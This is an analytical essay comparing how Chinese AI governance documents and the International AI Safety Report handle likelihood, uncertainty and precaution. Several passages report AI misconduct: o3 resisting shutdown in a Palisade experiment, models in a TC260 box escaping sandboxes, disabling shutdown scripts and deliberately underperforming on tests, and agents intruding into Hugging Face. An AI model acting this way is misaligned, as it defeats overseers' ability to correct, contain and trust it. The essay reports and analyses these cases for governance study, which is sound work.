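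The matrix also leaves out catastrophes. Jia and colleagues say that these combine extremely low probability with deep uncertainty and need a separate assessment by specialists. This is one of the few Chinese statements about the likelihood of catastrophic AI risks, but they give no estimate or source for it. If the uncertainty is deep, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the probability is extremely low.

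### Risk assessment in the CAICT reports

In its December 2024 report, CAICT asks companies to estimate for themselves how much damage each risk they identify could cause and how likely that damage is, and then to attach a potential loss to the risk. CAICT recommends tools such as probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident down into a chain of events and estimates the chance of each. It also suggests simulating, for example, how the effects of an incident would spread through a social network. The method is close to the calculation in the example of the ministry and the AI-enabled attack, where the decision required both *p* and *L*.

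The company then decides how much risk it can accept, taking into account the law, industry standards and its own resources. A risk far above that level gets high priority, one close to it gets medium priority, and one far below it gets low priority. If the company cannot reduce a high-priority risk soon, CAICT advises it to consider delaying or cancelling the system. The company can accept a low-priority risk and keep monitoring it. It should review the priorities regularly, because both the risks and people's tolerance of them can change.

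CAICT explains how to make these estimates but does not make any. It cites more evidence than the entries in Framework 1.0 do, including a figure from the Chinese security company Qi An Xin that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000% in 2023. The figure is given without a starting number, so the rise could be from 10 cases to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. CAICT also cites the interim edition of the Report on how some conditions, such as competition between developers, can make several risks more likely and more severe.

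CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Research Report* (January 2026) ties risk assessment to the stages of a project. A company should set its criteria for acceptable risk while planning how to manage the system, and assess the possible effects on people and society when it defines the product's requirements. If the system later changes substantially, the company should reassess and grade the risk.

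The 2026 report is also more open about the limits of its knowledge. It says that its analysis covers only present technology, present uses and risks that have already appeared, and that people should admit the limits of their understanding of AI safety. It gives the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons as an example of an event whose probability is hard to calculate. Framework 1.0's entry on weapons does not mention this difficulty.

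CAICT has measurements for some other risks. In its own tests, hallucination rates were more than 10% for language models and more than 30% for models that also handle images. CAICT also reports an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs. Unlike a single case, this result gives a refusal rate, though only for the conditions of that experiment.

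The grading scheme that CAICT describes for finance, however, again leaves out likelihood. It combines four levels of autonomy with a risk level for each use, which depends on whether the use involves customers' money, the institution's own money or the wider market. These factors are much like those in Framework 2.0.

### Red and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI use thresholds based on tests of individual models. Their framework analyses a threat in three parts: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For a biological attack, the environment might be a model that anyone can download and run without monitoring, the source might be a small extremist group, and the capability might be the model's skill at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

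Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines two kinds of limits. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to it. A model that stays below the yellow line is in the green zone, where its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen safeguards and control access, and in the red zone, the developer has to suspend development or deployment.

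*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper that guided the laboratory's work, proposes the yellow line as an early warning that a system's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level. It adds that setting such thresholds requires scientific consensus on both the risks and the right limits, so the lines themselves are uncertain, not just a model's position relative to them.

The laboratory's result for biological and chemical risks is an example of this second kind of uncertainty. After testing 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers, the researchers wrote that they were "unable to rule out" that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and that they would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment to say more. Like the similar phrase about AI companies' tests in the Report 2026, "unable to rule out" describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability.

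The tests mainly measure the enabling capability, such as what a model knows about dangerous substances and whether it refuses to share that knowledge, so even a definite result would not give the probability of harm. To estimate the chance of an attack, the researchers would also need to know how many people would attempt one and whether they could obtain the model and the materials. A model could move from the green zone to the yellow without any change in these factors.

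The researchers tested for collusion, in which several AI agents work together, for example to commit fraud. They did not assign it a zone because, they say, this risk cannot be assessed from a model's capabilities alone. This was a careful choice, since a green label would have suggested that they had shown the risk to be manageable.

In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* updated the assessment for five of the original seven areas, with more complex cyberattack scenarios and tests of possible safeguards. The update does not cover biological and chemical risks, so it does not settle whether the 2025 models belonged in the yellow zone.

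### Where the "no likelihoods" description fits

Of the Chinese documents that grade or measure risk, Framework 2.0 fits the description best. It grades systems by what they do and whom they could affect, without estimating how often they fail. The description does not fit Chinese writing on AI risk in general. Jia and colleagues score probability, though only roughly, and CAICT both tells companies to estimate it and publishes some failure rates. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a mixed case, because it measures capabilities and explains where its tests are inconclusive but does not estimate how likely an attack is.

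The description applies much more widely to catastrophic risks. Jia and colleagues exclude these risks from their matrix, CAICT considers the probability of AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons hard to calculate, and the laboratory could not place most models in a zone for these weapons. Neither these three sources nor the Report give a number.

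## The balance of "development and security"

A risk grade or a yellow line can help officials rank dangers, but officials also have to weigh those dangers against what AI could do for the economy. Chinese policy texts describe this task with the formula *tongchou fazhan he anquan* (统筹发展和安全). *Tongchou* means planning several things as a whole, so officials are meant to pursue development and security together.

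### From national security to AI

The formula of "development and security" comes from China's national security doctrine. In April 2014, Xi Jinping told the country's new National Security Commission that development is the foundation of security and security the condition of development. In his report to the 2017 party congress, he called coordinating the two a major principle of how the party governs. Security in this doctrine covers the economy, culture and technology as well as the military. A strong Chinese AI industry therefore counts as security as well as development, because it makes the country less dependent on foreign suppliers.

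An earlier Chinese text, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (Governance Principles for the New Generation of Artificial Intelligence), called for coordinating AI's development with its *governance* rather than with security. A national expert committee published it in June 2019 and included safety as one of its eight principles, under the name "safe and controllable" (安全可控).

China's AI diplomacy came to pair development with security. On 18 October 2023, Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum. Two researchers at Alibaba and two at Tsinghua University wrote *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach), a 2024 draft for comment. It describes China's position that countries should hold to a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of security and put equal emphasis on development and security. TC260 opened the principles of Framework 1.0 with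 the same two phrases.

"Equal emphasis" (并重, *bingzhong*) is a stronger claim than *tongchou* ("coordinate"). A ministry that spent nine-tenths of its AI budget on development could still say it had coordinated development and security, but it could hardly say it had given them equal emphasis. In practice, officials often use the two expressions interchangeably.

"Inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) means that regulators should let new products onto the market and watch for harm, instead of banning whatever existing rules don't cover. The premier's annual report to parliament applied the phrase to emerging industries in 2017. China's 2023 measures on generative AI include, in a single article, equal emphasis on development and security as the principle and "inclusive and prudent" as the manner of supervision.

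### The principles in the three Frameworks

Framework 1.0 has four numbered principles. SESEC reports that Framework 2.0 kept the overall structure. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, pointed to a new principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Framework 3.0 includes all five principles. The last column of the table compares Framework 3.0 with Framework 1.0, so some of the additions may date from 2025.

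| Principle in Framework 3.0 | Since | Added since Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 包容审慎、确保安全 (be inclusive and prudent, ensure safety) | 1.0 | Supervised trials of new products; risks to human survival |
| 风险导向、敏捷治理 (risk-oriented, agile governance) | 1.0 | Grading by scenario, intelligence and scale, with measures to match |
| 技管结合、协同应对 (combine technology and management) | 1.0 | Little of substance |
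| 开放合作、共治共享 (open cooperation, shared governance) | 1.0 | A role for the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| 可信应用、防范失控 (trustworthy use, prevent loss of control) | 2.0 | The whole principle, now with a warning about agents |

The official notice for Framework 3.0, as carried by Xinhua, lists "strengthening risk awareness and ensuring safety and controllability" as the guiding principles and does not mention "inclusive and prudent". Someone who read only the notice might conclude that TC260 had dropped the permissive phrase and that China was tightening its policy.

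The full text shows otherwise. The notice repeats a sentence from the preface, and on the next page TC260 still uses "inclusive and prudent" as the heading of its first principle, so the full text contains both phrases. The sentence on risk awareness adds some emphasis, since it is missing from the preface of Framework 1.0, but "safe and controllable" had been a Chinese AI principle since 2019.

Under the first heading, TC260 has added text on both development and security. It now recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision, and says these should leave room for making and correcting mistakes. It also lists risks to "human survival and development" among those that need timely measures. In 2024, the list began with national security and ended with the rights of individuals. The order is now reversed, starting with the rights of the public and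 ending with the survival of humanity, though this change may only be for tidiness.

The paragraph above the five principles has changed in a similar way. TC260 added a mention of research into shared norms for catastrophic AI risks and dropped a clause from 2024 on safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests. But it kept the core of the paragraph, which calls for equal emphasis on development and security and describes innovation as the "first task" (第一要务) and preventing risk as the "starting point and ultimate goal". An official could cite this paragraph to justify either approving a product or delaying it.

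### What the formula leaves open

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether factories can use an AI agent to buy their electricity. The agent would save them 30 million yuan, but it has a 5% chance of causing a blackout that would cost 1,000 million, an expected loss of 50 million. Let *w* be the weight the regulator gives to security relative to development. The regulator approves the agent if

30 > *w* × 50

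which means if *w* is below 0.6. One official with a weight of 0.5 approves the agent and another with a weight of 1 refuses it, and both can say that they coordinated development and security. The formula names two goods without an exchange rate between them.

"Equal emphasis" fixes the weight at 1 only if both goods are measured in the same unit. Money is a reasonable unit for a blackout but much less suitable for "ideological security", which TC260 also lists among the things AI can threaten. The regulator also could not calculate the expected loss without a probability such as the 5%, which entries in a risk list don't provide.

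The formula also doesn't assign the burden of proof. If nobody has shown whether the agent would cause a blackout, it is unclear whether the company selling it must show that it is safe or the grid operator must show that it isn't. A sandbox trial is a sensible way to get the missing evidence when mistakes are small and reversible, but it is less reassuring for systems that might escape the sandbox. In a box in Framework 3.0, TC260 describes models that broke out of their isolated test environment and intruded into real outside systems, models that disabled shutdown scripts, and models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test. OhmyNews was therefore right that the document contains real cases, although TC260 attributes them only to "relevant industry reports".

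TC260 does not say how many such cases would justify stronger action. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. This is an unusually open statement of uncertainty for the series. The committee asks for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) but does not specify any observation that would trigger a stronger response.

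The closest thing to a trigger for action is the promise of timely measures against risks that endanger the public's rights, the public interest, national security or human survival. But almost every listed risk endangers at least one of these, so the promise does not establish which risks to deal with first.

TC260's second principle partly fills this gap by matching measures to risk grades, although the grades mostly reflect severity and scale. The regulator would also need good tests. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that China urgently needs more regular professional testing to detect polluted training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails. For now, the weight given to development and to security in each case depends largely on political judgement.

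### Which side weighs more

Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025, while the party was promoting its AI+ Plan to spread AI through the economy, society and government, that China "weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice". They think Beijing hopes to avoid a hard choice by relying on technical standards and model evaluations, which can guide companies without burdensome new regulation. The phrase "first task" in the Frameworks supports their point about rhetoric, though party documents commonly use it to describe development.

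The researchers from Alibaba and Tsinghua put the case for development more bluntly. They end their draft by claiming that unknown risks can only be solved through development, and that "not developing is the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk". They also worry that hype about AI leads regulators to treat possible dangers as present ones, and so to regulate too much and too early. Premature regulation is one half of the evidence dilemma, and Alibaba has an obvious commercial interest in emphasising it. But the researchers also propose a response to risk, a United Nations panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, which would give governments better evidence to weigh.

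The view that development weighs more than security is least convincing for political content, which is the main concern behind China's binding AI rules and where security has often outweighed convenience for companies. Sheehan and Singer also thought that Beijing's detailed work on risks and countermeasures might be giving "real weight" to what had been mostly symbolic talk about safety. Their overall judgement therefore averages over very different risks, and it predates Framework 3.0.

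Others deny that development and security compete, as Xi did in 2014 when he called security the condition for development. In the foreword to its January 2026 report, CAICT describes AI adoption as a "development flywheel", in which innovation and use speed each other up, and argues that the industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside it. This is plausible for ordinary reliability, since a hospital will not keep paying for software that misreads scans. It is less plausible when most of the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. A developer gains from an early release but would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so safety and profit can conflict for a long time.

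In an article published on 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also called for "high-level security" and effective governance to drive the healthy and orderly development of AI, as the Singapore newspaper 联合早报 (Lianhe Zaobao) reported in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. The first of the six risks he lists is that fabricated videos and rumours threaten the political environment, and the fourth is that "certain countries" use their lead in AI to restrict others. His remedies include better monitoring and early warning, but also more research on chips and AI software, and national pools of data. The research and data pools are development policies that he recommends on security grounds, so a decision to give security more weight could speed up Chinese AI as well as slow it down.

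A third interpretation is that the formula lets the government change its priorities without changing the text. Statements from that September fit this well. On 14 September, the day after Chen's article, TC260 again made innovation the first task. On 15 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered questions about American warnings, including one that AI could kill everyone. According to ETV Bharat, he said that Beijing puts equal emphasis on development and security and is committed to "holding on to the bottom line of security". Two days later, CCTV News quoted Li Yangchun, of the state academy for cyberspace research that helped draft Framework 3.0, using the same phrase to introduce sandboxes that give innovators room to make mistakes. Within one week, officials had used "equal emphasis" both to reassure people about catastrophic risk and to advertise leniency towards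 companies.

The phrase also fits different accounts of how fast China regulates. In September 2025, Yao Xu of Fudan University argued in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* that the commitment to both innovation and security explains why Beijing has moved "swiftly and strategically" on AI governance. That same month, Geopolitechs observed that the government had become much more cautious after an earlier wave of policy enthusiasm, and that the CAC had not rushed to add binding laws after its rules on generative AI. Both accounts may be correct about different years, since the pace of lawmaking changed while the commitment stayed the same.

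This third interpretation fits the evidence best, partly because it would fit almost any evidence. A better test would be a decision in which development and security clearly conflict, such as whether a regulator delays a commercially valuable Chinese model because of a harm that has not yet occurred. One such decision would be stronger evidence of the relative weight given to each goal than another year of speeches.

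### Proportion in the Report

The Alibaba and Tsinghua researchers claim that all the major economies, not only China, say they want both development and security, but differ in which they put first and what they mean by each. The Report 2026 also stresses the benefits of AI, and it doesn't specify how to weigh them against the harms either. It differs in tying action to the "severity and likelihood" of a risk.

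Critics can check a policy against the Report's standard. If a government bans a useful medical system because of a danger that good studies have found to be tiny, opponents can cite the studies to argue that the ban is out of proportion. Under "development and security", the government can reply that it gave security more weight in this case, and opponents can only say that they would have weighed the two differently.

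The advantage is largest for harms that people can count, such as fraud. The Report gives no probability for loss of control, so a minister who wants to act in proportion to the risk has to make a political judgement about its likelihood, much as a Chinese official does.

TC260 also accepts proportionality in principle, since it wants measures to match risk grades. If the committee added likelihood to the factors that determine those grades, Chinese regulators could weigh risks roughly as the Report describes without changing the "development and security" formula.

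## Whether country, language or type of document explains the difference

China's policy formula alone does not explain why the Frameworks include no likelihoods. A Chinese committee drafted the Frameworks in Chinese as lists for people who write and apply standards. The Report is a review of research that an international group wrote in English. Comparing only these two documents can't show which of these differences matters. Other texts can help, such as an American risk list or a statement signed by Chinese scientists.

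### An American risk list

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile, also known as AI 600-1, in July 2024, about six weeks before Framework 1.0. It supplements the AI Risk Management Framework, which Sheehan and Singer compare with the Chinese series. NIST names 12 risks of generative AI, including false statements, privacy violations and help with chemical or biological weapons, and suggests about 200 actions for managing them.

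NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, but it does not rank the 12 risks or give a probability for any of them. Like CAICT in China, it leaves the estimates to the organisations that use its guidance, and asks them to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify.

However, NIST tells readers more about the evidence than TC260 does in Framework 1.0. In its entry on weapons, NIST cites research in which language models gave little help beyond an ordinary search engine, and concludes that the models of the time did not substantially increase the likelihood of an attack. That conclusion is now old, but readers can see what it was based on. NIST also included only risks with some empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from future systems, so its list doesn't include an AI seizing control from humanity,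 which is on TC260's list.

The type of document explains the missing probabilities quite well, since an American agency writing in English also left them out of its list, though one list is a small sample. The type of document does not explain why none of the 26 entries in Framework 1.0 cites a study.

### The United Nations panel

China has no obvious official counterpart to the Report. CAICT comes closest, because it publishes some failure rates and admits the limits of its knowledge, but much of its text is advice to companies. The Report is not any government's official position. Chinese experts helped write it and also belong to a newer body that reviews the evidence on AI for governments.

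The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July. Fudan CGAIG's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from a governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that the panel's 40 members come from all five UN regional groups. Two, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, are from China. The members express "broad consensus", though none has to endorse every point. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

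The panel ends by listing seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including jobs, productivity and the misuse of biology and chemistry, but it does not define a scale for likelihood or confidence. On biological and chemical misuse, it writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. TC260 makes much the same claim about expertise in its entry on weapons, without the caveat about the extent of the risk. It could have added one in a few words without turning its list into a research review.

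The panel uses numbers to show how far experts disagree about AI's economic effects. In the lowest forecasts it cites, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output grows roughly tenfold. It also cites a large survey in which experts disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how far AI would advance. This detail is more useful to a labour ministry than a summary of what "some experts" and "others" believe.

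The panel is less careful elsewhere. It writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy, but gives no probability, time frame or grade for the evidence. Loss of control isn't among the seven areas of low confidence, although the panel presents these only as examples. The panel also refers to "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but later says that experts disagree about whether recent examples show AI-enabled interference. The Report's summary also sounds surer than its detailed text.

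The United Nations panel also adopts the evidence dilemma, which it calls "serious but not insurmountable". It keeps the warning that evidence may arrive too late to act on, which the Report dropped in 2026. This suggests that scientific reviews discuss the quality of evidence whether or not their authors include Chinese experts. But the two reviews are hardly independent examples, because Bengio co-chairs the panel and the panel cites his Report for the dilemma.

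### What Chinese scientists sign and write

A group of scientists from China and elsewhere has gone further than the UN panel and put a date on a risk. They met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 for the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started in 2023. The participants signed a joint statement, which Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University, AIR, published in English and in an official Chinese translation in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

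The signatories write that, if present trends continue, even groups and individuals with very few resources "will gain access to certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". This is stronger than a forecast of "about a year" because it sets a latest date, around April 2027. But the forecast is conditional, and the word "certain" leaves some room for argument about whether it came true.

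The signatories are less definite about biology, where AI "may" give new actors access to dangerous capabilities "in the near future". They mention loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead and give no date for it. A reader can therefore tell which danger they expect first. In Framework 1.0, by contrast, TC260 uses "can" for both cyberattacks and weapons.

The London statement also weakens the argument that document type explains the difference. Like a risk list, it pairs each danger with measures, such as protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks and screening orders for synthetic DNA, but it still gives a time frame. However, the signatories were trying to persuade governments, which gave them a reason to choose "will" over a more cautious word, and they did not state how confident they were. The statement also doesn't show how the Chinese signatories would have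 written on their own.

Two texts from Fudan University are better for that purpose. In their commentary *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, research assistants Liu and Yuan (2026) promise to explain the Report's key trends. In the English abstract, they ask whether "we" have become safer since the previous edition or face a more complex landscape, which is close to a question about likelihood. They present the Report there as a summary of trends and don't mention its grading of evidence, but the abstract is too short to support much of a conclusion.

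A longer Fudan report from July 2026, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence), challenges the use of probabilities (Yang Qingfeng et al., 2026). It describes the usual method of risk assessment as identifying a risk, quantifying it and then governing it, based mainly on how probable an event is and how bad the consequences would be. It gives the Report 2026 as an example of this method and describes Concordia AI's red and yellow lines as a similar approach.

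They accept the method for ordinary AI but argue that it fails for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for four reasons:

- The risk develops gradually through people's dealings with the AI and has no clear boundary.
- Nobody can reasonably estimate its probability, because the AI may behave in new ways and people may come to depend on it unpredictably.
- The consequences can't be added up or compared simply once AI affects how people think and feel.
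- The people at risk are themselves changed by the technology.

Their main example is a 36-year-old American who formed an emotional attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot and died by suicide about two months later. His father has sued Google. The case supports the point that harm can develop inside a relationship. It supports the claim about probabilities less well, because Gemini is not a superintelligence and researchers can measure part of the danger. The United Nations panel, for instance, cites studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions when people used chatbots for mental health.

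Disagreement over probabilities does not follow national borders. Yang and colleagues in Shanghai object to such numbers, although they make the Report sound more quantitative than it is, since it gives no probability for loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor at Princeton likewise reject probabilities for human extinction, while Jia and colleagues, also in China, score probability in their risk matrix.

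This fits Brian Tse's view that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in framing and priority. Reuters quotes him in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard in September 2026. The story describes the American debate as focused on whether advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, and reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight. A government with that view will probably ask a committee for countermeasures before estimates.

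Country explains little about how scientists write, but more about which documents governments sponsor. Britain funds a secretariat for an evidence review, while China's internet regulator guides a committee that writes standards. Even this difference is partly due to the type of agency rather than the country, as the American list from NIST shows.

### How readers in China and Britain understand "likely"

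Language could matter even if experts agree, because a Chinese reader may understand "likely" differently from an English reader. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Lost in translation?* using the climate panel's seven probability phrases. They recruited 110 first-year psychology students at University College London and 84 at Shandong Normal University in China. The students saw each phrase separately and gave the number from 0 to 100 that best matched what an expert would mean by it. The Chinese phrases came from the panel's own translation of its 2007 report.

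In a second study, the researchers asked the same question of 80 people in London's Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan, China. The table shows the median Chinese answers for the three phrases at the high end.

| Phrase | Intended probability | Chinese students | Visitors to the Jinan park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (几乎确定) | Over 99% | 86.5% | 80% |
| Very likely (很可能) | Over 90% | 70% | 70% |
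| Likely (可能) | Over 66% | 50% | 50% |

The typical Chinese reader understood "likely" as an even chance, the same as "about as likely as not". An earlier study cited by Harris and colleagues found that Chinese speakers used *keneng* (可能), the word for "likely", for probabilities from 20% to 95%.

British readers came closer to the intended meanings than Chinese readers but still did badly. Only two of the British students, and none of the Chinese, gave numbers within the intended range for all seven phrases. Among the students, 37% of the British and 6% of the Chinese put the phrases in the right order. Among park visitors, 20% in London and 9% in Jinan did so. The Jinan visitors did better than the London visitors on "very unlikely". One participant in London was overheard choosing a high number for "exceptionally unlikely" because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

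Part of the problem was a bad translation. The climate panel had translated "unlikely" as 不可能, which means "impossible", so 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues used a better translation (不大可能) to compare the countries.

These results are limited partly because participants saw the phrases without a climate statement or the table of intended probabilities that the climate panel prints in its reports. The Jinan visitors were also older and better educated than the Londoners, and after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education, the tendency to give answers nearer 50% was no longer clearly stronger in Jinan. The researchers also can't separate the effect of culture from that of translation.

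Speakers of other languages have the same problem. A later study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), found that people in every sample and language read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped everywhere. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, apparently about the same research, says the survey covered 10,000 people in 24 countries. The phrases were understood as intended by 27% of people, and by 40% when the numbers were included.

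Language can't explain why the Frameworks give no likelihoods, because TC260 could print a percentage in Chinese as easily as NIST could in English. But language is a good reason for TC260 not to rely on the word *keneng* alone if it ever adds likelihoods.

### Words that change in translation

The official translations of AI documents show how easily a statement of likelihood changes between English and Chinese. The London statement was translated from English into Chinese. The passages from Framework 2.0 come from *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) that prints the Chinese text beside an English version.

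| Passage | English | Chinese | Meaning of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, cyberattacks | Some damage is "now likely" | 难以避免 | Hard to avoid |
| London, conclusion | Significant damage "is likely" | 可能 | Possible or likely |
| London, biology | AI "may" spread dangerous capabilities | 可能 | Possible or likely |
| Framework 2.0, loss of control | AI "may" make a sudden leap | 不排除 | Not ruled out |
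| Framework 2.0, weapons | Terrorists "may be able to" acquire knowledge | 将 | Will, if controls are ineffective |

The Chinese version of the London statement translates "likely" as almost certain in one place and as *keneng* ("possible") in another. Because "may" is also translated as *keneng*, Chinese readers lose much of the distinction between the cyber danger, which the signatories consider likely, and the biological one, which they consider possible.

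The changes in Framework 2.0 are relevant to the criticism that the series does not express uncertainty. "Not ruled out" describes the limits of what people know, as does the Report's similar phrase about AI models and biological weapons. AI companies based that phrase on test results, though, and TC260 cites none in this entry. According to Reuters, the Chinese text of Framework 1.0 uses the same phrase about loss of control. TC260's English version omits it, so people who read only the English will think the committee was slightly less careful than it was.

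The entry on weapons changes in the other direction. In Chinese, TC260 warns that extremists and terrorists *will* exploit AI to acquire knowledge about weapons if controls are ineffective, while in English it says only that they "may be able to". The Chinese claim is stronger, but it depends on controls failing, and TC260 does not say how likely that is.

Harris and colleagues recommend adding numbers because numbers need no translation. But large numbers can be mistranslated, as they were in the London statement. In English, the signatories write that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿) and tens of millions of lives (数千万), which is about a tenth of the English figure for money and ten times the figure for lives. Percentages are safer, since Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand and by a hundred million,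 which probably makes such errors more likely.

Some terms also lack an agreed meaning even before translation. Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote the CISS glossary entry, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" (失控) in Chinese literature. He proposes defining it as either a system failing to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or people being unable to effectively oversee it and intervene.

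He also suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" of a particular act only if there is proof that it directly ordered that act. By analogy, a company that sets up an AI agent and leaves it to work overnight might have overall control of the agent but not effective control of each thing it does.

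Li's definition is much broader than the Report's, which covers only cases where people have no clear way to regain control. A delivery robot that strays from its planned route meets the first part of Li's definition, even if someone can switch it off a minute later. A Chinese expert using Li's definition could put the chance of a loss of control next year at nearly 100%, and a British expert using the Report's could put it at 1%, even if they agree about what AI will do.

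## What each way of writing implies for precaution

Two governments can agree on what AI might do and how likely it is but still act differently because one wants more proof before it restricts a product. The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting without full proof. The best-known versions come from environmental policy, and some are much more demanding than others.

### From Rio to the worst case

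In June 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro agreed on a weak version of the precautionary principle, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It says that governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much or because it considers the threat minor.

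A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners went further in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if some causes and effects "are not fully established scientifically", and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A regulator following the Rio version needs some reason to restrict a new chemical, whereas under the Wingspread version the manufacturer has to show why the regulator should allow it once someone has raised a credible threat.

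Under a third version, meant for catastrophes, the decision-maker ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited form of this rule in 2006. He would use it only if the feared outcome is realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities, taking the risk would bring people little that they need, and the worst outcome would be unacceptable. Loss of control over AI may meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because people who expect AI to cure diseases think holding it back would mean giving up a great deal.

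### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. If a country bans nuclear power to prevent an accident, it may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A regulator applying the principle would have to forbid the ban as well. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the dangers of the new technology and forget those of the alternative. But he accepts a narrower rule for catastrophic risks.

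There is already an example from AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI whose weights anyone can download, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. More tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work, so restrictions intended to stop attackers had hindered a victim. But anyone can also modify a model like GLM-5.2 and pass it on with little oversight. Under the strong principle, a regulator could therefore object to both the restricted models and the downloadable ones.

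The usual reply to Sunstein is that precaution has to be proportionate. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that a precautionary rule must not rule out the measure it recommends. A regulator therefore has to judge a measure's side effects by the same standard as the original threat. If several measures pass, the regulator should choose the least costly one that works.

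Such a measure may exist in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers offer certain cybersecurity and biology products only to organisations they have vetted. A hospital's security team can then use a tool that an anonymous criminal can't. A small company under attack may not have time to get approved, but vetting is still better than having to give the tool to everyone or no one.

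Proportionality doesn't determine how much evidence a threat needs before a regulator should consider it. Without some minimum, the regulator would have to consider every threat anyone could describe.

### Harm, evidence and remedy

Any precautionary rule needs three parts: a harm threshold (how bad the possible outcome must be), an evidence threshold (how strong the evidence for the threat must be), and a remedy (what someone must do once both thresholds are met). For example, if a virus could kill thousands of people and two laboratories have found it in poultry, a rule might require farmers to cull the affected flocks.

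| | Harm threshold | Evidence threshold | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Threats to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures; the proponent has the burden of proof |
| Worst-case rule | Catastrophe | A realistic possibility | The option with the least bad worst outcome |
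| Report 2026 | Describes severity but sets no threshold | Grades evidence but sets no threshold | Describes many options and chooses none |
| Framework 1.0 | Named harms, a few of them called "serious" | None | Measures for each group of risks |

Even the Rio version is incomplete, since it says that certainty is too much to ask without saying how little is enough.

Bengio and colleagues provide most of what a government needs to set the first two thresholds, and a long list of possible remedies for the third part. These include audits, staged releases, if-then commitments and outright prohibitions, and they note some of the difficulties, such as getting people to agree on red lines and enforce them. They don't choose among the remedies, because policy recommendations are outside their remit. The closest they come is general advice, such as that policymakers dealing with cyberattacks "must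 therefore strike a careful balance" between defence, open research and safeguards. This advice leaves about as much undecided as the Chinese formula on development and security.

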